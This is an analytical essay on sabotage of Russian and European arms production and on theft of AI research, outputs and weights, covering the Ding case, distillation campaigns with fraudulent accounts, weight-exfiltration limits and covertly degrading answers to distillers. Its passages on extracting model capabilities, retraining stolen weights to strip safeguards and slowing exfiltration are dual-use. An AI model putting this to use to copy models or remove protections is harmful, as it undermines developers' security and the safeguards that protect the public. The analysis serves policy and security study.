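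In a war, a halt in American missile production might matter within weeks, so Chinese intruders who had spent years copying a manufacturer's files could have much less reason not to sabotage its machines.

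## Russian and European arms factories during the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how well modern arms industries withstand attack. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine has openly attacked Russian weapons plants and their suppliers with drones and missiles. European governments accuse Russia of secretly sabotaging companies and transport links in countries that arm Ukraine. Russian output of shells, missiles and drones has still grown enormously, and there is no good public evidence that sabotage has reduced European arms production.

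Ukraine usually announces its strikes on Russian factories, so outsiders know who was responsible but often cannot tell how much damage was done. When a factory burns elsewhere in Europe, the damage is easy to see, but investigators may need years to establish whether anyone ordered the fire and, if so, who.

### Russian output since 2022

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* estimates how many shells, mortar rounds and rockets of at least 100 millimetres Russia produced in 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia ramps up shell production in preparation for next war* (2026) gives the service's figure for 2024, and Defense News' *Estonian spies believe Europe’s collective deterrence push is working* (2026) gives its figure for 2021. The missile and drone estimates come from HUR, Ukraine's military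 intelligence agency, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *GUR* (2026) and NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes* (2026).

| Weapons | Estimated Russian output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery ammunition | 400,000 a year | 2021 |
| Artillery ammunition | 4.5 million a year | 2024 |
| Artillery ammunition | about 7 million a year | 2025 |
| Ballistic missiles | up to 110 a month | October 2026 |
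| Ballistic and cruise missiles together | more than 200 a month | October 2026 |
| Strike, decoy and reconnaissance drones | about 10,000 a month | October 2026 |

Russia's missile and drone production has also grown. In 2022 Russia was still buying long-range attack drones from Iran. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Russia fired more than eight times as many ballistic missiles at Ukraine in 2025 as in 2023, although some may have come from existing stocks.

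The Estonian service's estimate for shells may be too high. The service thinks Russian troops fire 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day, and it cites Ukrainian assessments that about half of what they fired in late 2025 came from North Korea. If all these figures are right, Russia put more than 2 million of its own rounds into storage in six months. This is possible, since the service also believes Russia is rebuilding its reserves. But LB.ua (2026) reports that Russia plans to make only about 4 million shells and mortar rounds in 2026, while the Estonian estimate for 2025 is at least 5.7 million.

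The missile figures are no more reliable. Kyiv Independent's *Russia has capacity to produce over 200 ballistic, cruise missiles per month* notes that HUR did not reveal how it obtained its data. According to RBC-Ukraine's *One ballistic missile per five hours*, Ukraine's defence ministry said in November 2026 that Russia makes a ballistic missile every five hours. That is 144 in a thirty-day month, about 30 per cent more than HUR's upper figure. Ukrainian officials also have conflicting motives, since a high estimate helps them ask allies for air defence missiles and a low one would show that their strikes are working.

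Raising output has somewhat reduced quality. HUR reports that some Kh-101 cruise missiles failed to separate properly from the bombers carrying them, so whole batches went back to the factory. It also says that Russia suspended production of the Kinzhal missile because it was inaccurate, and used the capacity to make other ballistic missiles.

Russia began the war with up to 20 million rounds in storage and idle factory capacity, so its peacetime output greatly understated how much it could supply. Its factories raised production in 2022 and 2023 mainly by bringing that capacity back into use, and later growth came from new investment. Iran and North Korea have supplied another 5 to 7 million rounds since 2023. Firing 15,000 rounds a day uses about 5.5 million a year. If the Estonian estimate is right, Russian output could fall by a fifth and still cover that. If output is closer to 4 million,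 Russia would already need imports or reserves to sustain that rate.

### Damage to Russian plants

Ukraine's air and drone strikes on Russia increased from about 580 in 2023 to 7,244 in 2024 and 6,176 in the first half of 2025, according to CSIS. Most of these did not hit arms factories. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *New analysis reveals scale of Ukrainian attacks on Russian industrial capacity* (2026) drew on more than 700 Telegram channels and found about 3,400 strikes on industrial targets since the war began, half of them on electricity or oil and gas. Ukrainian agents also work secretly inside Russia. In June 2025 they launched drones from lorries parked near air bases, but they were targeting bombers rather than arms factories. Most of the reported damage to arms production has come from overt attacks.

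Lasting damage is most likely to be found in the explosives industry, because it depends on a few chemical plants. The Estonian service reports that only two Russian sites, at Berezniki and Novomoskovsk, make concentrated nitric acid in useful quantities, and that a major disruption there would probably affect all ammunition production. Ukrainian drones hit the Novomoskovsk plant on 14 and 26 June 2026. According to UK Defence Journal (2026), British analysts found from satellite images that the strikes had destroyed cooling equipment, a pipeline and a storage building, and judged it "highly likely" that the attacks had disrupted production. The analysts did not estimate the lost capacity or the repair time.

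Four months later HUR still put production of the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile, at about 65 a month, in line with Russian plans. Either the damage at Novomoskovsk was limited or Russia had enough acid from stocks and Berezniki. Shell production may have suffered more, since it needs much more explosive, but the Estonian estimates end in 2025.

The Sverdlov plant in Dzerzhinsk is Russia's only maker of RDX and HMX, two powerful military explosives, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukrainian Armed Forces drones attack explosives plant in Dzerzhinsk* (2026). Drones reportedly attacked it in April 2026, at the end of August and on 4 December. James (2026) notes in *Ukraine strikes one of Russia's largest explosives manufacturers* that Ukraine's General Staff reported explosions and a fire after the December attack but gave no assessment of the damage. The attacks were roughly four months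 apart, and a pause of about that length in American raids helped the German ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt recover.

Ukraine has sometimes returned to a target much sooner. It attacked the Nevinnomyssk Azot chemical plant, which makes ammonium nitrate, twice in one week in May 2026. Drones hit the plant's industrial zone again on 26 November, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones attack key Russian fertilizer plant linked to explosives production* (2026), so the plant was apparently still worth attacking six months later.

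Claims that an attack has permanently disabled a plant have a poor record. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* called the loss of the Tambov gunpowder plant "irreplaceable in the short term". *Beyond refineries, Ukraine targets Russia's explosives and missile-fuel chain* (Katola, 2026) reports that drones attacked the same plant again in December 2026. Ukraine would have had little reason to attack a plant that could not recover, though it may have wanted to stop repairs.

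The Votkinsk plant, which helps make the Iskander, is a similar case. ArmyInform's *Three military factories, two arsenals and a missile test range* (2026) claimed that Ukrainian cruise missiles had destroyed one of its workshops on 21 February 2026. A month later a Ukrainian official said that attacks on chemical plants had caused a serious shortage of missile warheads, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine explains why strikes on Russia's defense industry are decisive* (2026). HUR's October figures show no lasting effect on Iskander production. The workshop may have made parts for other missiles, since Votkinsk also produces intercontinental ones, or the plant may have recovered within eight months.

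The evidence of lasting loss is better for oil refining. Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine's deep strikes hit their targets* explains that Russian engineers can repair refineries fairly easily after drone attacks. But an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, said in RUSI's *ITV News at Ten* (2026) that the campaign had definitely affected Russian refining capacity. Both can be right if Ukraine hits refineries faster than engineers can repair them, as the Allies did with German synthetic fuel plants. Refineries also burn easily, so a small warhead can do a lot of damage.

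The effect of attacks on electronics and drone factories is harder to judge. British analysts thought that Ukrainian attacks had probably disrupted microelectronics production in the first half of 2026. Ukraine has also repeatedly hit Atlant-Aero, a maker of drone parts in Taganrog, but *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the largest drone plant, at Alabuga, was untouched. It also says that Western officials privately expected such attacks to slow production, force firms to disperse and raise their costs, but not to stop output.

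### What cheap drones can and cannot do

Ukraine can attack factories deep inside Russia without an air force capable of reaching them. Its drones have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). They carry no crew, so Ukraine can replace 100 lost drones with only money and production time, and heavy losses need not interrupt the campaign as they did over Schweinfurt.

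RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) uses Ukrainian military data and interviews to show how few Ukrainian munitions reach their targets. Ukraine typically sends 100 to 150 drones, costing 20,000 to 80,000 dollars each, against a well-defended target. About ten arrive, so each arrival costs between 200,000 and 1.2 million dollars. The drones' small warheads often do negligible damage that workers can quickly repair. By October 2025, fewer than 10 per cent of the munitions used in the campaign had reached a target, and fewer still had any effect.

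Ten drones carrying 75 kilograms of explosive each would hit a plant with three-quarters of a ton. The average Allied raid on the German fuel plant at Leuna dropped more than 800 tons, though far less accurately. Ukraine partly makes up for the difference by choosing plants where flammable or sensitive materials can spread the damage. A machine shop with a concrete roof is a much harder target. Heavier cruise missiles could change this, so the survival of Russian factories under small drone attacks is weak evidence of how they would fare against larger warheads.

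Russian air defences have also learned from experience. RUSI reports that nearly 70 per cent of Ukraine's guided rockets hit their targets in 2022, but often only about 8 per cent did in 2025. In late 2025, however, Russia was using air defence missiles faster than it was making them. Russia assembles the Pantsir, a short-range system that protects many factories, in Tula, where the main plants lie within eight kilometres of one another. Ukraine had not managed to damage the key facilities there. If it did, a shortage of Pantsirs would make every other factory easier to hit, a cumulative effect that separate attacks on shell or drone plants do not have.

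### Suspected Russian sabotage in Europe

Counts of Russian sabotage in Europe vary widely. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) keeps a database of confirmed and suspected cases. *How Russia is waging a shadow war against the West*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports that the IISS counted six significant incidents in 2022. UNN's *Russia has intensified hybrid attacks on European infrastructure since 2022* (2025) gives the IISS count as 33 for 2024, about four times as many as in 2023, and 11 for the part of 2025 that it had covered. By these figures, incidents rose 5.5-fold between 2022 and 2024. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* reports that attacks quadrupled in 2023 and nearly tripled in 2024, an almost twelvefold rise over the same period.

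S&P Global (2025) also found a decline in 2025 but interpreted it as a change of approach and expected more sabotage in 2026. Some of the decline may reflect how long investigations take. The Moscow Times' *Russia linked to 151 hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022* (2026) reports that the International Center for Counter-Terrorism counted at least 151 plots and attacks in four years. Its researchers include only cases they can confidently attribute to Russia, so they often add cases late. Germany's security agencies alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, so most suspected cases probably never meet this stricter standard.

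Arms makers are only one kind of target. According to CSIS, Russia has mainly attacked transport, government, critical infrastructure and industry. The best-known cases involving arms makers or freight differ greatly in how firmly anyone has linked them to Russia:

- In July 2024 incendiary parcels caught fire at DHL freight hubs in Germany, Britain and Poland. This is the best-supported case, because Lithuanian prosecutors have accused people linked to Russian military intelligence of organising it. German intelligence warned that Russian sabotage had almost caused a plane crash. StratNews Global's *Russia’s expanding sabotage threatens Europe* reports that researchers regard the parcels as test runs.
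- Also in July 2024, CNN reported that American intelligence had discovered a Russian plan to kill Armin Papperger, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, a German company that makes shells and armoured vehicles for Ukraine. The report relied on unnamed Western officials, and Russia denied it.
- In May 2024 a fire destroyed a Berlin factory belonging to Diehl, whose IRIS-T air defence system Germany has supplied to Ukraine. Rovner and colleagues mention the fire in their account of recent sabotage but do not establish who caused it. Unnamed security officials have blamed Russia in the press. The factory mostly made metal parts for cars, so its loss probably did little to IRIS-T production.

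Investigators have good reason to be cautious. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) cites Der Spiegel reports that a Ukrainian team blew up the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022. It also cites a Washington Post article in which officials blamed accidents for damage to undersea cables.

None of these counts measures lost production or late deliveries. IISS's *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025) concludes that Russia has so far failed in its primary aim, but describes that aim largely in political terms, such as undermining public support for Ukraine. Sabotage may have caused unreported delays to individual shipments. Ukraine was short of Patriot air defence missiles in November 2026, but heavy Russian attacks and slow production explain the shortage well enough without sabotage.

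### Saboteurs hired by the job

Russia's choice of agents may explain why the damage has been limited. After European governments expelled hundreds of Russian spies, Russian intelligence services increasingly hired people online for single jobs. The Gendarmerie nationale's *Russian Clandestine Action*, a French police research note, describes most of these recruits as young people, often with criminal records, who want quick money. They receive no training. In one French case, two men said they had been paid around a hundred euros to spray-paint images of coffins on a newspaper building.

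Intelligence services often avoid sabotage because they fear losing a good source. That fear does not apply to a man hired over Telegram to burn down a warehouse, because he has no secrets to supply. If the police arrest him, his employers lose very little and can deny any connection.

Such recruits are unlikely to know which machine a factory cannot replace, and may not be able to get near it. StratNews Global reports that the quality of Russia's recruits has declined and that many operations have become easier to detect. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to stop arms production, but it may matter little if the main aim is to frighten the public or make governments spend more on guards.

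### Whether modern supply chains have more bottlenecks

Germany's experience in the 1940s may be a poor guide because modern weapons depend on more specialised parts. A factory then could make plain bearings instead of ball bearings, but a factory today cannot easily replace a radar chip or the software that engineers used to design it.

Russia's arms industry has many sole suppliers. RUSI identifies the Anozit plant as Russia's only supplier of ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel. The Yefremov rubber plant is the country's only maker of polyisobutylene, and Ukraine says it produces fuel components for the Iskander missile. The Insider's *Explosions heard near rocket fuel plant and Rosatom CHP plant* (2026) counts at least three reported attacks on the Yefremov plant in twelve months.

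Relying on single plants for materials should worry a manufacturer because small risks at each plant combine into a large one. Suppose a missile needs ten materials, each from a single plant, and each plant has an independent 5 per cent chance in a given year of closing for longer than stocks last. The chance that missile production stops that year is about 40 per cent. If the manufacturer finds substitutes for five of the materials, the chance falls to about 23 per cent.

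Before the war, Russia's gunpowder industry depended almost entirely on cotton cellulose from Central Asia, but the Estonian service thinks it has very probably replaced some of this with cellulose from Russian wood and flax. Russia might also be able to buy polyisobutylene abroad if Yefremov, its sole domestic supplier, closed.

Russia's reliance on imports makes its arms industry more vulnerable to blocked sales but can protect its supplies from bombing. In 2024 Russian companies received about $42 million worth of test equipment under the American brand Keysight, mostly through China and Hong Kong. Radar makers use such instruments to check and calibrate their products. Ukraine cannot bomb the factories that make the instruments. Its allies could block the sales, but RUSI's *A Methodology for Degrading the Arms of the Russian Federation* judged that Western efforts to cut off military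 components had not yet had a material impact. RUSI also describes Russian designers' dependence on foreign software as an opening for hackers to disrupt design work or introduce faults into the designs.

The objection is therefore partly right. Russia has many potential bottlenecks, but Ukraine has mostly attacked them with small warheads, often months apart, and Russia could draw on stocks and foreign suppliers. The war does not show what would happen if a sole supplier closed for a year.

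European arms makers may be more exposed to sabotage than Russian ones because they had less spare capacity in peacetime. Russia's state-owned ammunition companies rely on subsidies and sell an older type of 152-millimetre shell for less than about 1,050 euros, several times cheaper than similar Western shells. This earns little profit but can keep factories open until a war. CSIS reports that four European countries signed a contract worth almost 6 billion dollars in 2024 for Patriot missiles from a new German factory. Other factories would struggle to make up for a long stoppage at such a plant, because demand already exceeds supply. A saboteur would probably need an insider who knew the machinery to cause a stoppage that long, and Russia's hired arsonists rarely have that kind of access.

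## Theft of AI research, model outputs and model weights

A rival can take four things from an AI company: research ideas, code and engineering know-how, model outputs, and weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A spy has to recruit an employee or break into a network to copy a missile maker's drawings. An AI company also has secrets that only a spy could reach, but it sells answers from its best models to millions of strangers, and a rival can train its own model on those answers.

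| Stolen item | What the thief gets | What he must still supply | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Knowledge of which methods work | Engineers, data, chips and time to apply them | Often within months, as others publish or rediscover the method |
| Code and know-how | Tools for building and running large training systems | Similar hardware, and engineers who can adapt the tools | Over a few years, as hardware changes |
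| Model outputs | Examples of a better model's answers | A fairly good model of his own, and chips to train it | When a better model appears, though his own model keeps what it has learned |
| Weights | The finished model | Chips and software to run it | With each better release |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some parts of the field move much faster than others.

### Ideas and code

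A stolen idea can save weeks of research even if it fits in one short message. Suppose a laboratory is testing ten approaches to a problem, each test takes three weeks, and only one approach works. A team that tries them one at a time in random order will need sixteen and a half weeks on average. A thief who has read a message naming the right approach needs three. A rich laboratory can run all ten tests at once, so the theft would save it chips more than time.

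Ideas also spread without theft. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and a paper describing its training method. A spy who had stolen OpenAI's method in September would have had only a few months' use of it before DeepSeek published a similar one.

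The best-documented theft of engineering know-how was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files covered the chips Google uses to train large AI models and the software that links thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he circulated a company document that claimed experience with Google's system and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

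On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* said the theft was for China's benefit. But on 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of espionage while letting the trade-secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He did so because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended, during the months when he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government.

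On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than 189,000 dollars in restitution. Mint and Business Today also report a fine of 25,000 dollars, but Miller (2026) puts it at 2,500 dollars in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

In his August ruling, the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at the sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. Ding persistently copied files but was much less effective at using them. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former American defence official who tracks such cases, told The Wire China (2026) that Ding advertised Google's software in China and "went on a marketing spree" in search of investors. This looks more like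 private ambition than a state operation. Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, after he had done most of the copying.

To build a supercomputer from the files, Zhisuan would also have needed thousands of advanced chips, which American export restrictions make hard to buy in China, and engineers to adapt Google's designs to whatever chips it could get. Ding's lawyers told the court that Zhisuan was defunct. The case still shows that an employee could take hundreds of confidential files from one of the world's richest technology companies over a year, files that a better-organised buyer could have put to more use.

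### How distillation works

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants its model to write better software might send the teacher several hundred thousand programming problems, run the programs it returns, discard those that fail, and train its own model on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

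Researchers at Google developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech systems, as Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In that form, the student model learns from the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible output. If the teacher gives one possible next word a 70 per cent chance, another 20 per cent and a third 10 per cent, the student can learn from all three numbers. A customer who receives only finished text sees a single word, and would have to repeat the question many times to estimate the probabilities. This is one reason distilling a model from outside takes many exchanges.

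A company that distils a rival's model also needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), they collected about 16 billion tokens between them. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 900 times as many. The companies therefore had to get most of their training text elsewhere, and they needed chips and engineers to train on it.

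Distilled text can matter far more than its volume suggests, because developers use it late in training to teach a model that already contains many facts how to reason, write code or carry out long tasks. It is also cheap, since 16 billion tokens would cost 240,000 dollars at 15 dollars per million, a typical price for a good commercial model in 2025. The teacher model's developer may have spent hundreds of times as much learning how to produce such answers.

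### The American accusations

Anthropic says that the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might well have as many, so the campaigns could be hard to spot by checking accounts individually. Anthropic had the records to see the pattern across accounts, but it also competes with the companies it accused and wants the government to act against them.

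In April the White House made a similar accusation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to extract the capabilities of American models.

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory dated 8 September 2026 from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies believe the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They describe a grey market in "transfer stations" (proxy services that hide where a request comes from)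 and premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. In one of their more recent examples, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. Both appeared after the period the agencies give, and too late to help train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models and been careless about the dates. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so using it required no deception.

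These errors do not undermine the main accusation, which matches what Anthropic had reported from its own records. But they make the agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, harder to accept without more evidence. Chinese companies have also published original research, and copying a model's answers cannot supply a base model or the systems to train it. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the agencies provided no evidence. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and would have disputed the advisory in any case, but outsiders do have to take most of the agencies' findings on trust.

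Some distillers may not need false accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. It is harder for an AI company to stop customers from selling old conversations than to close fraudulent accounts.

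### China's reply

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations baseless, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and complained that American security agencies were protecting private commercial interests, according to the translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also called the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

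The ministry's charge of double standards has some basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that American companies have themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own. However, Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use. Using those weights is different from opening false accounts to get access to Claude, because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights or sell access to it in China.

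### Whether distillation is theft, and who directs it

Most distillation is not theft. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate, and AI companies regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Toner told the senators that academics also distil commercial models, and that people in the field largely accept this if the researchers are not building a competing product.

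Covert distillation is harder to classify, because espionage takes information that its holder wants to protect, and AI companies sell their models' answers. But they try to keep competitors from collecting millions of those answers, and they often hide the model's full reasoning. A company that uses false identities to get around those limits and copy the model's abilities is therefore committing theft in this sense, even if it pays for every answer. Buying conversation logs from their owners is less like espionage, although the buyer may know that the original user broke a contract.

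American law gives AI companies less protection than the word "theft" suggests. The agencies mostly accuse the Chinese companies of violating terms of use, which is normally a matter for a civil court, and American copyright does not cover machine-written text that has no human author. Fraudulent accounts may break other laws. Tom's Hardware notes that AI companies trained their own models on pirated books and on web pages copied without permission. This weakens their moral complaint but does not affect whether distillation helps a rival state, which is the American government's concern. An article in Just Security argues for government action on the grounds that extracted capabilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services.

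No public evidence shows that the Chinese state directed any of these acts. A judge found insufficient evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government while he was copying files. Anthropic accused companies rather than the state. The three agencies go further, judging that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government can be aware of something without ordering it. They may know more than they published. The Soviet state, by contrast, is known to have commissioned thefts. Beijing can also gain from the copying without ordering it, because it can use what its companies build.

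The cases are therefore better evidence of how easy AI technology is to copy than of whether states prefer theft to sabotage. A company does not want to sabotage a model it is learning from, and the model would be hard to damage with only a customer account.

A company can start from the distilled answers of a rival's model and improve its own model through research, as Soviet physicists improved their bomb after copying the American one. Distillation may leave the company with more money and chips for that research. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, has argued that China can never get ahead because its companies distil American models. That would be right about a company that did nothing else, because a model that only imitates another will rarely surpass it.

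### Why weights are different

Chinese engineers had trouble copying Russian jet engines even with Russian training, because drawings do not convey tacit knowledge. Model weights are different because they are the finished product, so someone who has them can run the model without the skill its developers needed to train it.

Running a model from its weights takes little skill. Universities, small companies and hobbyists download and run openly published models every day. In early 2023 the American company Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Someone put them online about a week later, and amateurs were soon running the smaller versions on home computers. A secret model might need more work, because its developer may have written special software for its own chips, but a competent team would still find it much easier than building a jet engine from drawings.

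Weights also contain everything that distillation can extract. A thief who runs the model on his own computers can see the probability it assigns to every word and all of its hidden reasoning, and can query it as much as his chips allow without anyone noticing. He can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar point about illicitly distilled models, which it thinks are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons.

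No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, though a company might not notice such a theft or might not want to announce it. The three agencies accuse the Chinese companies of collecting outputs. Those companies probably did not have Claude's weights, because they would then have had little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts. The accounts are weaker evidence that Chinese intelligence lacked the weights, since it could keep a stolen model for its own use.

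### How well companies protect weights

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, including attacks through staff, suppliers and networks, and proposes five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers judged that no company could yet reach it, and expected that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

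Companies have strengthened their defences since then. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had limited how quickly data could leave the systems holding its weights. Such a limit can slow a theft considerably because the files are so large. For example, a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would fill a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. If the company limited unexplained traffic to 1 megabit per second, copying would take about three months, giving security staff much longer to notice. But a terabyte also fits on a small drive that a person can carry out of a building, so companies also need controls on people and hardware.

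Anthropic did not claim that its 2025 measures would stop a sophisticated state that specifically targeted it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safer the leading companies' weights are in late 2026, because the companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret. A company has to keep copies of a model's weights on many machines to serve paying customers, so it cannot lock them in a room with no network connection, as it could with a missile design.

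Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the American agencies now want developers to treat model outputs as another way for secrets to leave the company. Even if a developer protected its weights perfectly, a rival could still copy some of the model's abilities from its answers.

### The limits of a stolen model

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory. If the file is a terabyte and each chip holds 80 gigabytes, a single copy needs at least thirteen chips, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. An intelligence service could easily afford that. Running 10,000 copies, to serve a large economy or do research on the scale of a leading company, would take 160,000 chips. Export controls on chips therefore reduce the value of stolen weights, though they do little to stop a state from using a few copies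 for something like hacking.

A thief also learns very little from the weights about how to build the next model. They do not include the training data, the record of failed experiments or the software that kept the training run going. Tacit knowledge matters here too, and a team that has only ever run other people's models will have little of it.

A stolen model quickly becomes outdated. Suppose the leading companies release a better model every four months and the thief's own programme is twelve months, or three generations, behind. The thief steals generation 10 on the day of its release and can use it immediately, but everyone's research continues at the same pace.

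| Months after the theft | Leaders' newest model | Thief's own newest model | Best model the thief can use | Generations gained by theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A state that steals a model matches the leaders for four months. After a year, its own programme has produced a model as good as the stolen one, and it is three generations behind again. If it needs three months to get the stolen model running, it loses more than a third of the total benefit, because it misses most of the period when its advantage is greatest. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could still use the American bomb design four years after the Americans had tested it.

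The theft in the example is worth much more if the thief has repeated access. A thief who takes the newest model once a year will be one generation behind on average instead of three, and one who can take every release will never fall behind. Either thief has a strong reason to keep his source secret and not to use it for sabotage, because the weights he can copy in four months' time are worth more to him than those he has already copied.

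The thief can also use the stolen model for research. If it helps the thief's engineers work a third faster for a year, they will finish generation 11 by month 12 instead of generation 10. They will then be eight months behind instead of twelve, and will stay eight months behind even after the stolen model is obsolete. The size of this effect depends on how much of AI research the model can do and whether the thief has enough spare chips for the extra experiments. If models become good enough to do much of the research themselves, the fact that stolen models become obsolete will be a much weaker reason to dismiss the theft of weights.

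A short lead may also be enough for some purposes. An intelligence service that had four months with the best available model for finding software vulnerabilities could gain years of access to foreign networks.

### Answering suspected distillers with altered text

AI companies have few ways to punish a distiller in another country. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plans the White House announced in the spring would worry Chinese laboratories. In September the three agencies advised AI companies to make copying less rewarding as well. They recommended that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which Hsiao considers the most striking part of the advisory.

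Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* describes how a company can respond to suspected distillation of its model. It can give the suspect shallower reasoning, vary how the model reaches the correct answer, or make the style inconsistent. It can also switch the account to a weaker model without telling the user. Once it has confirmed the distillation, it can alter the answers themselves, also without notice.

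The CIA exploited Soviet theft in a similar way when it let Soviet agents collect faulty goods. Whether altered answers amount to sabotage depends on what the company changes. If it only withholds its best reasoning, that is denial, because it is selling the distiller a worse product. Planting errors for the student model to learn is sabotage, since it degrades a rival's work through that rival's supplies, as the CIA did. The agencies say they want to reduce what distillers gain, which is closer to denial, but their advice on confirmed cases allows both. Tampering directly with a rival's model would require access to the rival's own systems, whereas a company that alters its answers only has to wait for the distiller to collect them.

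Distillers can test the answers they receive, though this takes time. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An engineer can run a stolen program to see whether it works, or send the same question through several accounts or to several companies' models and compare the answers. Errors in legal analysis or in a long chain of reasoning are harder to find automatically. Altered answers should therefore do the least harm in programming, one of the skills the distillers have most wanted.

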